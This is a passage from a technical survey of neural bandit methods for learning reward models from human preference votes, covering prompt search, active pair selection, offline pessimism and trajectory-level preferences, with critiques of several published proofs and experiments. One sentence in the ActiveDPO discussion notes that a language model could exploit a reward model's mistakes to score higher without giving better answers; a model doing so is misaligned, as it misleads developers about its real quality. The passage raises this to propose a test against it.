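The guarantee covers only answers on the list used to define B, the kernel matrix and d̃. Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards new answers with high predicted rewards. Extending the list to every answer the language model might write would increase d̃ and B, perhaps enormously. Verma and colleagues propose the bound as a possible measure of a reward model's quality, but it depends on B, which is unknown.

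For a fully fine-tuned reward model, held-out comparisons are more informative. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,838 pairs for development. If a model ranks 70% of that many independent pairs correctly, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, whatever the width or kernel. Held-out accuracy measures average performance on similar data, not the error for each pair.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models. It found that retraining on a captioning model's own outputs made the reward model better at choosing that model's captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

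## Prompt optimization and choosing which responses to compare

Each comparison takes a person's time, so developers want to collect the ones that most improve a reward model. Verma and colleagues propose having a language model write many responses to each prompt and letting their algorithms choose which two a person compares. The same exploration bonus can guide a search for a good prompt. In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) list prompt selection and alignment among the parts of a language-model system that bandit algorithms can improve.

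Four systems apply the gradient bonus to these problems. *Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses NeuralUCB to search for instructions that make ChatGPT perform well on a task. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces APOHF, which uses votes instead of INSTINCT's numerical scores. Neural-ADB (Verma and colleagues) selects which questions to label as well as which answers to show. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) computes the bonus from the gradients of the language model being trained.

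| | INSTINCT | APOHF | Neural-ADB | ActiveDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 10,000 ways of eliciting an instruction | 200 prompts, or 50 answers per question | 10 artificial arms per context | 3,000 pairs of answers per iteration |
| Reward model | one hidden layer of 100 units | two hidden layers of 32 units | two hidden layers of 50 units | language model with 2 to 7 billion weights |
| Input | activations of a frozen language model | embeddings from a frozen encoder | random vectors | the text itself |
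| Bonus | gradient, diagonal matrix | gradient difference | gradient difference | compressed gradient difference |
| Feedback | accuracy scores | simulated votes | simulated votes | votes from a scoring model |

### Searching for an instruction

Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to output the second letter of each word and has some examples but no instruction that works. INSTINCT prompts Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to write the instruction from five examples. INSTINCT also places a *soft prompt* before the examples, which is a short series of word vectors that need not match any real words. Changing the soft prompt can change the instruction that Vicuna writes. ChatGPT then follows the instruction on a validation set, and its accuracy is the reward.

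The arms are 10,000 soft prompts. For each one, Lin and colleagues record the 5,120 activations in Vicuna's final layer at the last word and feed them to a network with 100 hidden units. Because Vicuna's weights never change, Lin and colleagues can compute all the activations in advance, which cut the average run from 78 minutes to 29. Each run scores 40 random soft prompts and then 125 that NeuralUCB chooses with ν = 1.

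The network has about 512,000 weights, so the full gradient matrix would take about 1 TB, and INSTINCT keeps only its diagonal. This approximation was probably unnecessary, because with at most 165 scored arms, the exact bonus needs only a 165 × 165 matrix of inner products and about 340 MB of stored gradients.

INSTINCT had the highest accuracy, sometimes tied, on 11 of 20 harder tasks. Its average rank among five methods was 2.1, slightly better than the 2.25 of EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites instructions. But on the second-letter task, INSTINCT reached only 10%, while APE, which samples instructions from a language model and refines the best ones, reached 75%. INSTINCT's accuracy rose to 97% when ChatGPT rephrased each of Vicuna's instructions before scoring, so the candidate instructions mattered far more on this task than the rule for choosing among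 them.

The budget of 165 scores also leaves out tuning. For one of the three repetitions of each task, Lin and colleagues tried nine combinations of soft-prompt settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Such tuning would be impractical for a system that learns from a user's votes.

APOHF optimizes prompts for users who have no validation set, without using Vicuna or soft prompts. ChatGPT writes 200 candidate prompts at the start, and MPNet, a text encoder, turns each into a vector. A small network estimates each prompt's score, and APOHF chooses two prompts by the same rule as NDB-UCB. The user sees the output of both and votes for one. After each vote, APOHF retrains the network from new random weights. At the end, it recommends the prompt with the highest estimated score among those whose outputs the user has seen.

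Lin and colleagues ran APOHF for 150 votes on 30 instruction tasks. On the second-letter task, the recommended prompt's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% after four votes. On a sentiment task, accuracy was still 0% after 60 votes and reached 90% after 120.

They also used APOHF to choose among 50 ChatGPT answers to each of ten questions. They cycled through the questions, so each received 15 of the 150 votes. In a third experiment, DALL-E 3 generated images from 200 descriptions, and the aim was to match a hidden target image. The network's inputs came from the generated images, so DALL-E 3 had to generate all 200 before the first vote.

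Of the four systems, INSTINCT and APOHF come closest to meeting the theorems' assumptions, because they train a small network from random weights on frozen features. APOHF also chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so a guarantee restricted to listed inputs would cover every prompt it could recommend. But under the T¹⁴ condition, 150 votes would require a width of about 3 × 10³⁰, and APOHF's layers have 32 units. At width 32, the linearization error is about 450 even with λ = 1, leaving out the constant, logarithm and depth factor. Both systems also depart from the theorems by computing gradients at the current weights and penalizing distance from zero instead of from θ₀.

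APOHF's own theoretical argument is more modest. Lin and colleagues assume a linear reward and valid error bars, and bound the regret of a single round by 1.5 νσ. They then use the neural tangent kernel to justify replacing the linear features with network gradients.

### How noisy the votes were

Lin and colleagues simulated the votes in all of these experiments by drawing them from the BTL model, so the BTL assumption holds by construction. For the instruction tasks, the hidden reward was each prompt's measured accuracy. For images, it was the similarity to the target according to CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors. For answers, it was the output of a GPT-2 model trained to predict helpfulness.

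The votes were also much more consistent than people's votes are likely to be. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so without rescaling, a perfect prompt would beat a useless one only 73% of the time. Lin and colleagues rescaled all rewards to a standard deviation of 10. If the rewards are roughly normal, the better of two randomly chosen prompts then wins about 96% of the time.

APOHF's advantage over the other methods shrank as the noise in the simulated votes grew, and at the highest noise level all methods performed about equally. How much APOHF would help real users therefore depends on how consistent they are, which simulated votes can't measure.

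The rescaling also makes the regret theorem useless. Among 200 normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 10, the largest difference is typically about 55, so 1/κ_μ is about 10²⁴. APOHF used ν = 1 for text and ν = 10 for images.

### Choosing the question as well as the answers

A developer with a large collection of unlabeled questions can also choose which ones to collect votes on. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) showed that choosing questions uniformly at random can leave a constant shortfall in reward. For example, if one question in 10,000 concerns drug doses, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no such question about 90% of the time.

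Neural-ADB borrows their remedy. It first finds the most uncertain pair of drafts for every question and picks the question whose pair has the largest σ. It then chooses two drafts as NDB-UCB or NDB-TS would, except that they must be different. After T votes, it recommends for each question c the draft π(c) with the highest network output. Verma and colleagues measure success by the *worst suboptimality gap*,

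Δ = max over c of [max over a of f(c, a) − f(c, π(c))].

The gap is large if the recommendation is bad for even one question.

The theorem bounds Δ by a term of order √(d̃/T), omitting the dependence on κ_μ and B. The first part of the proof is sound if the error bars are valid. The recommended draft π(c) has the highest output, so the best draft a* can be better by at most νσ(a*, π(c)) plus the linearization error. The remaining task is to show that σ becomes small for every question.

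The proof does this through the smallest eigenvalue of V, because any z satisfies

‖z‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ ‖z‖ / √(λ_min(V)).

Verma and colleagues then take a matrix Σ_max that is at least as large as the expected outer product zzᵀ in every round, and conclude that λ_min(V) is at least T λ_min(Σ_max) minus a term of order √T. This step is wrong, because an upper bound on what each vote adds to V does not imply a lower bound.

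Suppose λ = 1 and every comparison has the feature difference (1, 0). After 1,000 votes, the direction (0, 1) still has an uncertainty of 1 because the learner has never explored it. But the identity matrix is a valid choice of Σ_max, and with that choice and δ = 0.05, the theorem implies that no vector of length 1 has an uncertainty above 0.035 after those votes. A wide network always has unexplored directions because it has more weights than votes.

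A weaker bound survives if the learner always shows the most uncertain pair among all questions. Adding votes never increases σ for any pair, so the largest σ that remains after T votes is no larger than any σ the learner has shown. The squared values shown add up to at most 2c₀(λ/κ_μ)d̃, as in the regret proof. The largest remaining σ is therefore at most √(2c₀(λ/κ_μ)d̃/T). Multiplying by ν gives a gap of order

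d̃/(κ_μ√T).

The corrected bound is larger than the published one by a factor of √d̃, in addition to the explicit factor of κ_μ. Verma and colleagues report an improvement of about √(d̃ log T) over earlier methods, so nearly all of it comes from the faulty step. With the constants from the earlier regret example and d̃ = 50, the corrected bound falls below the trivial limit of 2 after about 142,000 votes.

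Neural-ADB doesn't always show the most uncertain pair, however, and can get stuck on one question as a result. Suppose a carpet question has drafts A, B and C with estimated rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and that σ is 0.1 for A and B but 0.5 for A and C. A tax question has two drafts with σ = 0.4. Neural-ADB picks the carpet question because of C. With ν = 1, it then shows A and B, because B's optimistic value is 1.0 and C's is only 0.5. If comparing A and B gives no information about C, σ for A and C stays at 0.5, and the learner repeats this choice every round without ever reaching the tax question. A larger ν only delays the problem, since the learner stops showing C once νσ for A and C falls below about 0.9.

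Requiring two different drafts also invalidates the claim that Neural-ADB inherits the regret bounds of NDB-UCB and NDB-TS. If the best draft for every question has reward 0.9 and the second best has 0.7, the average regret of the two chosen drafts is at least 0.1 in every round, so cumulative regret grows linearly. This matters little to a developer who only wants good labels, but Verma and colleagues also recommend the method for medical treatment, where regret does matter.

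The experiments used artificial rewards with 20 features and ten arms, and no language model. The UCB version had a smaller worst gap than the competing methods on the square and sine rewards. It also had a lower average gap and regret on the square, sine and cosine rewards. Some of those methods also used a neural network, so the network alone doesn't explain the advantage. These results suggest that the selection rule can work well on typical problems, although the proof doesn't guarantee it.

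### Gradients of the model being trained

ActiveDPO drops the separate reward network and uses DPO's implicit reward instead. In each iteration, the current language model writes three answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO selects the pair that maximizes

‖g(x, y₁; θ) − g(x, y₂; θ)‖_{V⁻¹},

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and g is the gradient of the implicit reward at the current weights θ. It adds that pair to V and repeats until it has 50 pairs, then obtains the votes and trains the model.

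ActiveDPO can select the next pair without waiting for a vote on the last one, because V depends only on the gradients. If two pairs have the same gradient difference, of length 1, and V starts as the identity matrix, selecting one pair lowers the other's score from 1 to 0.71. This makes near-duplicates unlikely to fill the batch.

The corrected bound for Neural-ADB requires this kind of selection, which also avoids the multiplier ν because the choice doesn't depend on the estimated reward.

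Lin and colleagues shrink the gradients in two steps. They first take gradients only for the LoRA weights, which they put at 1% to 2% of the full model. For a model with 7 billion weights, each answer's gradient still takes about 0.3 to 0.6 GB, or roughly 1 to 2 TB for 3,000 answers. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers, or 33 kB. The gradients for all 3,000 answers then take about 98 MB, and V takes 268 MB. A random projection to this size typically changes a squared length by about 1.6%. In their tests, smaller projections led to worse results and larger ones did not help.

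They also rescale every gradient to length 1. Longer answers tend to have shorter gradients, so the original rule would favor pairs of short answers. Rescaling improved results on long-form questions and made little difference for summaries. But the rescaled score is no longer proportional to the error bar in Theorem 1, because that error bar depends on how strongly the weights affect the reward as well as on the gradient's direction.

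The score also doesn't depend on how predictable the vote is, although near-ties are the most informative. Lin and colleagues argue that the gradient captures the size and direction of the update a new label would cause, but the update also depends on the error in the predicted probability, which the selection rule leaves out. Weighting each pair by the slope of the sigmoid, as NeuralLog-UCB-2 does, would account for this predictability.

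Of the four, ActiveDPO departs furthest from the theorem's assumptions. Its reward starts at zero, as the proof requires, but Lin and colleagues state their guarantee for a wide, fully connected network trained with a proximity penalty, and they train transformers with the ordinary DPO loss. They acknowledge that nobody has proved the necessary kernel result for trained transformers in general, and the measurements of fine-tuning are mixed. The algorithm also trains on the newest batch in each iteration, whereas the proof assumes a fit to all past votes.

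ActiveDPO recomputes the gradients of earlier pairs after each round of training, so its score is closer to Yang and colleagues' Laplace approximation than to a bonus that uses gradients fixed at θ₀.

### Whether the gradient bonus helps

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the bonus from everything else that affects performance:

| Alternative to the gradient bonus | System | Result | Complication |
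|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | INSTINCT | 56.0% accuracy instead of 59.3% | no error bars |
| No bonus | APOHF | worse | may compare a prompt with itself |
| Random pairs, same network | APOHF | worse | tested only on choosing answers |
| Ensemble of ten networks | APOHF | worse | recommends a prompt by a random draw |
| Random pairs | ActiveDPO | lower reward | the same model labels and evaluates |

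In the first comparison, INSTINCT did better with the bonus than without it on 11 tasks, worse on four and equally well on one. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Nearly half of the average gain comes from a single task, unscrambling words, where accuracy was 65% with the bonus and 41% without. These results support only a small and uncertain average benefit, although Lin and colleagues call the improvement dramatic.

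APOHF's test without a bonus (ν = 0) is hard to interpret. The published rule picks the second prompt from the full list, so without a bonus it would pick the same prompt twice, and a learner that made only these comparisons would learn nothing. If the code excluded the first prompt, the test would be a fair comparison with greedy choice. Raising ν to 10 hardly affected the results. This makes sense because the measure counts only the recommended prompt, so the only harm in showing a poor second prompt is a less useful vote.

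The comparison with random pairs is more convincing. Lin and colleagues kept APOHF's network and its way of recommending an answer but chose the pairs at random, and performance fell substantially. But APOHF always includes the answer with the highest estimate, which random selection rarely does, so the gain could come from this greedy first choice instead of from the bonus.

The ensemble method, DoubleTS, trains ten networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It was the best method in earlier work on choosing answers, but APOHF outperformed it while training only one network per vote. DoubleTS selects both prompts by random sampling and also samples the prompt it recommends, so it may recommend a prompt that most of its networks rank below another. The comparison would be a fairer test of whether gradients measure uncertainty better than an ensemble does if DoubleTS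 recommended the prompt with the highest average estimate.

ActiveDPO provides the cleanest comparison with random selection at an equal number of labels. Lin and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on datasets of Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. ActiveDPO generally led to higher rewards than random selection, though in one setting the methods were about equal by the last iteration. Lin and colleagues expect selection to matter less for larger models and for very noisy data, and the noise experiment on APOHF agrees with the expectation about noise.

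APLP, a heuristic that uses the estimated reward difference between two answers, did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. The other competitor, the linear method of Das and colleagues, kept its original answers, while the rest of the methods generated new ones from the model as it improved. Its lower scores could therefore come from outdated answers rather than its selection rule.

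A reward model trained on human votes supplied ActiveDPO's labels and also scored the final answers. A language model that learned the reward model's mistakes would score higher without giving better answers. A separate group of human judges could test for this.

None of the four systems was tested with a bonus computed from the last layer of the same trained network. The linear bandit in APOHF's experiments comes closest because it uses frozen embeddings, but it also replaces the network's reward estimates with linear ones. Its poor results could come from either change.

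The missing test would take little compute on APOHF, whose last hidden layer has 32 units, so a last-layer bonus would need only a 32 × 32 matrix. An experimenter could keep the network, the first prompt and the way of recommending a prompt fixed, and vary only how the second prompt is chosen: at random, by the highest remaining estimate, or with a last-layer, ensemble or full-gradient bonus. For ActiveDPO, the analogous test would replace the compressed gradients with differences between final-layer activations. These require no backward pass through the language model, so selection would take less compute even if it worked only equally well.

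## Offline data and preferences over whole trajectories

Developers often train a reward model on existing votes. The learner can't ask for another comparison when it is unsure, so an exploration bonus serves no purpose. An offline learner still uses the error bar used to compute the bonus, but subtracts it from the estimated reward instead of adding it. A separate complication is that one vote may cover many steps, as when a user compares two whole conversations.

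### Subtracting the error bar

A *policy* is a rule for choosing a draft for each question. With a fixed log of votes, the aim is to learn a policy with a small *suboptimality gap*, which is the expected reward of a target policy minus that of the learned policy. The target is usually the best policy, but it can be any policy worth matching.

Picking the draft with the highest estimate can lead to overoptimization, because the network may overrate that draft. An online learner would show the draft, collect votes against it and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot collect new votes.

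A *pessimistic* learner ranks drafts by a lower bound on their reward. Votes determine only differences, so the bound is relative to a reference draft r:

s(x) = h(x; θ) − h(r; θ) − ν σ(x, r).

The choice of reference matters. In the earlier example, drafts A, B and C had outputs of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, and V had entries 20 and 4. With ν = 1, the pessimistic scores are:

| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
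|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.29 | −0.72 | A |
| B | −0.09 | 0 | −0.66 | B |
| C | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0 | C |
| Average of the three | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.46 | A |

Whichever draft serves as the reference wins, because there is too little data to establish that another draft is better. With four times as many votes of the same kind and unchanged outputs, V would have entries 74 and 10, and A would win under every reference. Because the reference always scores 0, the learner's choice is never worse than the reference, provided that the error bars are valid and the learner may return the reference.

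The gap follows in two steps. Let x* be the target's draft and x̂ the learner's choice, and ignore linearization errors. The error bar gives

f(x*) − f(r) ≤ s(x*) + 2ν σ(x*, r) and f(x̂) − f(r) ≥ s(x̂).

Since x̂ has the highest score, s(x̂) is at least s(x*), and subtracting leaves

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ 2ν σ(x*, r).

Only the target and the reference appear on the right-hand side, so the bound can be small even if the log contains almost no information about the other drafts. A greedy learner's bound is νσ(x*, x̂), which is large if the log hardly covers x̂. Neural-ADB recommends greedily, so its gap theorem requires σ to become small for every draft.

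This argument is a sketch. Theorem 1 of Verma and colleagues gives the error bar for any log whose pairs depended only on earlier votes, but none of the works discussed here contains the offline result for a network trained on preferences. The theorem's loose constants also make the resulting bound loose. Suppose λ = B = 1, δ = 0.05, d̃ = 10, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every vote compares the target's draft with the reference, with a scaled gradient difference of length 1. The bound then falls below the trivial limit of 2 only after about 1,800 votes.

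*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies learning from logged data with numerical rewards, using an overparameterized network. It measures the gap over the whole unknown distribution of contexts, whereas the sketch covers only the drafts on the list used to define B and d̃.

### Coverage of the target policy

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved an offline guarantee for general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood on the votes is at or near the maximum. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across these functions.

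After n votes, the gap is at most of order

(C/κ_μ) √(log N / n),

where N measures the size of the class, as in the bound for GINOP. The *coverage coefficient* C compares two errors of a candidate reward function: how far it understates the target's advantage over the reference, and its root-mean-square error on the logged pairs. C is the largest ratio of these errors in the class. It is large if some function agrees with the truth on nearly all logged pairs but is badly wrong about the target.

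For linear rewards with features φ, C is at most

‖E[φ(target) − φ(reference)]‖_{Σ⁻¹},

where Σ is the average outer product of the logged feature differences. This is the penalty σ in another scaling. With tangent features and many votes, 2νσ becomes approximately 2C√d̃/(κ_μ√n), so the sketch has the same form as the theorem, with d̃ in place of log N.

If the reference equals the target, C is 0, so FREEHAND does at least as well as its reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting the reference to the policy that produced the data.

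The theorem allows a class of neural networks and requires neither random starting weights nor a minimum width. But it assumes that the learner finds the exact best fit in the class and then maximizes over policies with an inner minimization over reward functions. Zhan and colleagues call this second step computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the constraint on the reward functions with a penalty. The size of the class is also a problem. If log N is roughly the number of weights, √(log N / n) is about 100 for a network with a billion weights fitted to 95,017 votes, before including the factors C and 1/κ_μ.

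### The tangent features of a trajectory

Suppose a user compares two ten-turn conversations. At each turn the assistant is in a *state* (the conversation so far) and takes an *action* (its reply), and the user's response leads to the next state. A *Markov decision process (MDP)* describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the reward of each step and the probabilities of moving between states. A *trajectory* τ is a sequence of H steps z₁, …, z_H, each consisting of a state and an action. (H is now a number, not the kernel matrix.) If the rewards of the steps add up to F(τ), the BTL model becomes

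P(τ beats τ′) = μ(F(τ) − F(τ′)), with F(τ) = f(z₁) + … + f(z_H).

Let the network score single steps and add up its outputs. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the tangent feature of a trajectory is

G(τ) = g(z₁; θ₀) + … + g(z_H; θ₀).

One can extend the theory by replacing Δg_s with G(τ_s) − G(τ′_s) in V and the exploration bonus, and using summed outputs in the loss. The proof of Theorem 1 still uses the balance equation, the mean-value theorem and the noise bound at the same steps. This extension is again a sketch, since none of the works discussed here proves it for a trained network.

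We can't tell from one vote which step produced the reward. If one two-turn conversation beats another, rewards of 1 and 0 for its turns explain the vote as well as rewards of 0 and 1. We can distinguish these two possibilities only with comparisons that combine the same steps in different ways.

### What grows with the number of steps

The limit on weight movement does not depend on H. All outputs are zero at θ₀, so a vote between two trajectories still costs log 2 at the start. Other quantities grow:

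- **Feature norm.** If two single steps have scaled gradients at most 1 apart, two trajectories can be up to H apart. The squared length is then H², or only about H if the differences at different steps are unrelated.
- **Linearization error.** Each step contributes an error of up to ε, so the error in a difference between two trajectories is up to 2Hε instead of 2ε.
- **Inverse slope.** Step rewards between −1 and 1 allow total rewards to differ by 2H, so 1/κ_μ is e^(2H) + 2 + e^(−2H).

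The table shows the effect on the pessimistic bound, with the same constants as before and every vote on the target-reference pair. The trivial limit is 2H.

| Steps H | Squared feature length, at most | Linearization error | 1/κ_μ | Votes until the bound beats the trivial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2ε | 9.5 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 25 | 10ε | 22,000 | 310 million |
| 10 | 100 | 20ε | 485 million | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

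The slope κ_μ has the largest effect. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of the matrix V start at λ/κ_μ, which is 485 million for ten steps, and each vote adds at most 100 in its own direction. A million votes on the same pair would therefore lower σ by only about 9%.

The required width also explodes. In the balance equation, an output error of order Hε multiplies a feature of length H, and the proof then divides by √κ_μ. Because ε shrinks only like m^(−1/6), the condition T¹⁴ becomes roughly

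H¹² T¹⁴ / κ_μ³.

For ten steps, this is about 10³⁵ times the width for one step.

Typical votes are much more informative than the worst case. If step rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the totals of two ten-step trajectories have a root-mean-square difference of about 2.6, where the inverse slope is about 15. A proof that weights each vote by its own slope, as the sharper analyses do for single comparisons, could therefore improve the result greatly.

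The factor H also depends on how the developer defines a step. A reward model that scores a whole answer at once has H = 1, however many words the answer contains.

### Pessimism over policies and unknown transitions

When responses are random, a policy leads to a distribution of trajectories. Let ḡ(π) and h̄(π) be the averages of G(τ) and of the summed network outputs over that distribution, and let π₀ be the reference policy. If the transition probabilities are known, the pessimistic score of π is

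h̄(π) − h̄(π₀) − ν √(λ/κ_μ) ‖(ḡ(π) − ḡ(π₀))/√m‖_{V⁻¹}.

The gap is at most twice the target's penalty plus 4Hε, by the same argument as for single drafts, provided that the linearization holds at every step the policies can reach. Maximizing the score is a hard planning problem because the penalty is the norm of a sum, so a planner can't split it into a penalty for each step and work backwards from the last step.

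If the transition probabilities are unknown, the averages themselves contain errors. Suppose the learner's predicted distribution of the next state is off by at most η in *total variation*, the largest error in the probability of any event. Over H steps, the distribution of trajectories is off by at most Hη. Total rewards span a range of 2H, so the expected reward is off by at most 2H²η. For ten steps and η = 0.01, this bound is 2, where total rewards span a range of 20. The learner has to subtract this bound too.

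Collecting more trajectories reduces the transition error, even without votes, because each trajectory contains up to H observed transitions. More votes on the same trajectories don't reduce it. When a language model writes a single answer word by word, the error is zero, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word. The error matters when a user or another system responds between steps.

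FREEHAND has a version for unknown transitions. It keeps a set of plausible transition models alongside the plausible reward functions and plans for the worst combination. The gap then has a second term of order

H r_max C_P √(log N_P / n),

where r_max is the largest total reward, C_P measures how well the data cover the target's transitions and N_P the size of the transition class. With rewards of order 1 per step, r_max is of order H, which gives the same factor H² as in the sketch.

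### Why covering each step is not enough

Suppose an assistant has two turns, and at each turn it either asks a question or gives advice. Every logged conversation follows one of two patterns, "ask, advise" or "advise, ask", and each vote compares a conversation of one pattern with a conversation of the other. The two actions appear equally often at each turn, so the log covers both of them at every turn.

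The votes still cannot identify the best policy. The two logged patterns tie if asking is worth 1 and advising 0 at both turns, and they also tie if these values are swapped. The best policy is to ask twice in the first case and to advise twice in the second, but no number of votes can distinguish the two cases. Any learner therefore risks falling short of the best policy by at least 1. Ratings of single turns would distinguish the cases.

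Zhan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Even when the log covers every step of the best policy well, the gap can stay above a constant no matter how many votes the learner has. Coverage of whole trajectories is enough, but it can be exponentially worse than coverage of single steps. If the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes half the time, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 for each step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a ten-step trajectory. In the worst case, the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the trajectory ratio.

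Additive tangent features can weaken the requirement, because the log only needs to cover the target's average feature difference rather than its exact trajectories. In the two-turn example, a few comparisons between "ask, ask" and "ask, advise" would provide the missing direction. Without them, the penalty on asking twice remains, and a pessimistic learner that starts from "ask, advise" keeps that policy. That policy earns 1 in both cases, which is the most any learner can guarantee.

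Zhan and colleagues also analyse votes on single actions. The voter compares two actions in the same state by the total reward each would lead to if the assistant behaved optimally afterwards. The slope then depends on how much one action can change that total, which may be far less than the range of reward over whole trajectories. But the voter has to foresee the best continuation after each action.

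### Learning online with general classes

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that, in each of K episodes, runs two policies and receives one vote. Its algorithm, PbOP, fits the vote probabilities and the transitions by least squares. PbOP keeps every policy that no other policy beats after allowing for uncertainty, then runs the two of these whose comparison is most uncertain.

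They don't assume the BTL model. The probability that one trajectory beats another can be any function in a given class, as long as some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If policies may choose at random, the users with circular preferences described earlier satisfy this condition, because choosing each of A, B and C a third of the time ties with every draft.

The regret, measured in probabilities of winning, is of order

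√(d_P H K log N_P) + √(d_T K log N_T),

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and N_P and N_T their sizes. No κ_μ appears, but for a sigmoid of d linear features the bound on d_T contains the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes. With ten steps and rewards between −1 and 1, this ratio is about 120 million, and it multiplies the second term of the regret.

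Chen and colleagues describe PbOP as computationally inefficient. It must search over policies that can depend on the entire history. With two actions, two possible next states and ten steps, there are already about 10³⁰⁸ such deterministic policies.

The analysis also covers episodes in which people compare n trajectories with one another. For a fixed number of trajectories, this lowers the second term by a factor of about √n but requires n − 1 times as many votes as comparing them in separate pairs.

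### Kernel models with one vote per episode

The May 2026 paper *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* replaces general classes with a known kernel, which makes the computation more manageable. Its algorithm, PROSTO, does the following in each episode:

1. It fits the step reward by regularized logistic regression on the summed feature differences of past trajectories.
2. It draws two random reward functions that vary most in directions the votes have not explored, and adds one to the reward estimate of each policy.
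3. It works backwards from the last step, using kernel regression to predict the value of the next state and adding a bonus for uncertain transitions.
4. It runs both policies from the same starting state and collects one vote.

PROSTO uses the random functions in place of the usual exploration bonus for rewards. That bonus depends on the whole trajectory, so it can't be computed until the episode ends, whereas PROSTO can evaluate a random function one step at a time.

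The theorem assumes that the reward function and the transition probabilities have small norms in the kernel's function space, that step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the kernel's eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−β) for some β > 1. The eigenfunctions must also be bounded. The cumulative regret over K episodes is then at most of order

(1/κ_μ) H^2.5 K^(1 − (β−1)²/(2β(β+1))),

up to logarithms and a term that grows more slowly in K but has a factor of H³. (The paper calls this weak regret, but it averages over both policies.)

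| Eigenvalue decay β | Cumulative regret in K | Episodes to halve the regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10/9 | K^0.997 | 10¹¹⁴ times more |
| 2 | K^0.917 | 4,096 times more |
| 5 | K^0.733 | 13 times more |

The first row uses the eigenvalue decay of the NTK for a ReLU network with ten-dimensional inputs. It is only an illustration, because the paper mentions the NTK as a link to neural networks but trains no network, and the NTK may not satisfy the theorem's condition on the eigenfunctions.

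The slow rates come mainly from predicting future value. The learner estimates the next state's value from the same data it uses for the regression, so the noise bound must hold for every value function that could arise. The logarithm of the number of such functions grows slowly with K for a linear model, but can grow like a power of K for a kernel.

The paper also proves a step that the tangent-kernel sketch needs. For kernels with this eigenvalue decay, the information gain of n trajectory comparisons is of order (nH²)^(1/β), up to logarithms and with a fixed regularizer. At β = 10/9, lengthening trajectories from one step to ten multiplies the bound by about 63.

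The bound again depends heavily on H. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H, so 1/κ_μ is about 22,000 when H = 10. Even with β = 3 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after about 10³⁵ episodes.

PROSTO's running time is polynomial in the number of episodes K, but the exponent can be large. For three-dimensional inputs, sampling the random functions on a fine enough grid can take K¹⁸ operations, or 10³⁶ for 100 episodes. In simulations with three-dimensional inputs, PROSTO's regret per episode fell over time, which is consistent with sublinear regret. These were small synthetic problems, so they don't show how the method would scale.

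### Hidden states

An assistant usually can't observe everything that matters about a user, such as whether the user is a beginner. It can only use what the user writes to form a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, June 2026) examines how errors in these beliefs affect the learned reward.

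The learner first estimates how hidden states change and which observations they produce. It uses this model to compute a belief at every step of the logged trajectories, averages known reward features over each belief, and sums the averages over the trajectory. It then estimates the weights of a linear reward by fitting a logistic model to the votes.

The bound on the error in these weights has three terms. The first is statistical and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of votes. The second comes from errors in the beliefs and the third from the regularization needed to control those errors, and more votes do not directly reduce either. The first two terms contain 1/κ_μ. With ten steps, features and reward weights of length at most 1, and an average belief error of 0.01, the second term alone can be about 400 million, while the weighted error cannot exceed about 42.

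The theorem also requires the hidden state to change quickly. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two hidden states, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Suppose users come in two types, and a user's type stays the same from one turn to the next with probability 0.9. Then κ_P is 0.2 and κ_Φ has to exceed 0.92, so the user's messages must reveal almost nothing about the type. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when states change slowly.

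Zolnouri and Cayci's neural version uses two networks, each with two layers of ReLU units. One predicts the next hidden state and the other predicts the observation, with a softmax turning the outputs into probabilities. Linearizing these networks adds errors that shrink as width grows. The analysis assumes the networks' weights are already close to the true ones, because the guarantee for learning the model covers only log-linear models. The reward remains linear in known features, and they mention a neural reward only as a possible extension.

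### The missing theorem for a trained reward network

| Result | Data | Reward or preference model | Neural networks | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | fixed log | general class | allowed, with an exact best fit | gap to the target policy |
| PbOP | online | general class | allowed, with an exact best fit | regret in probabilities |
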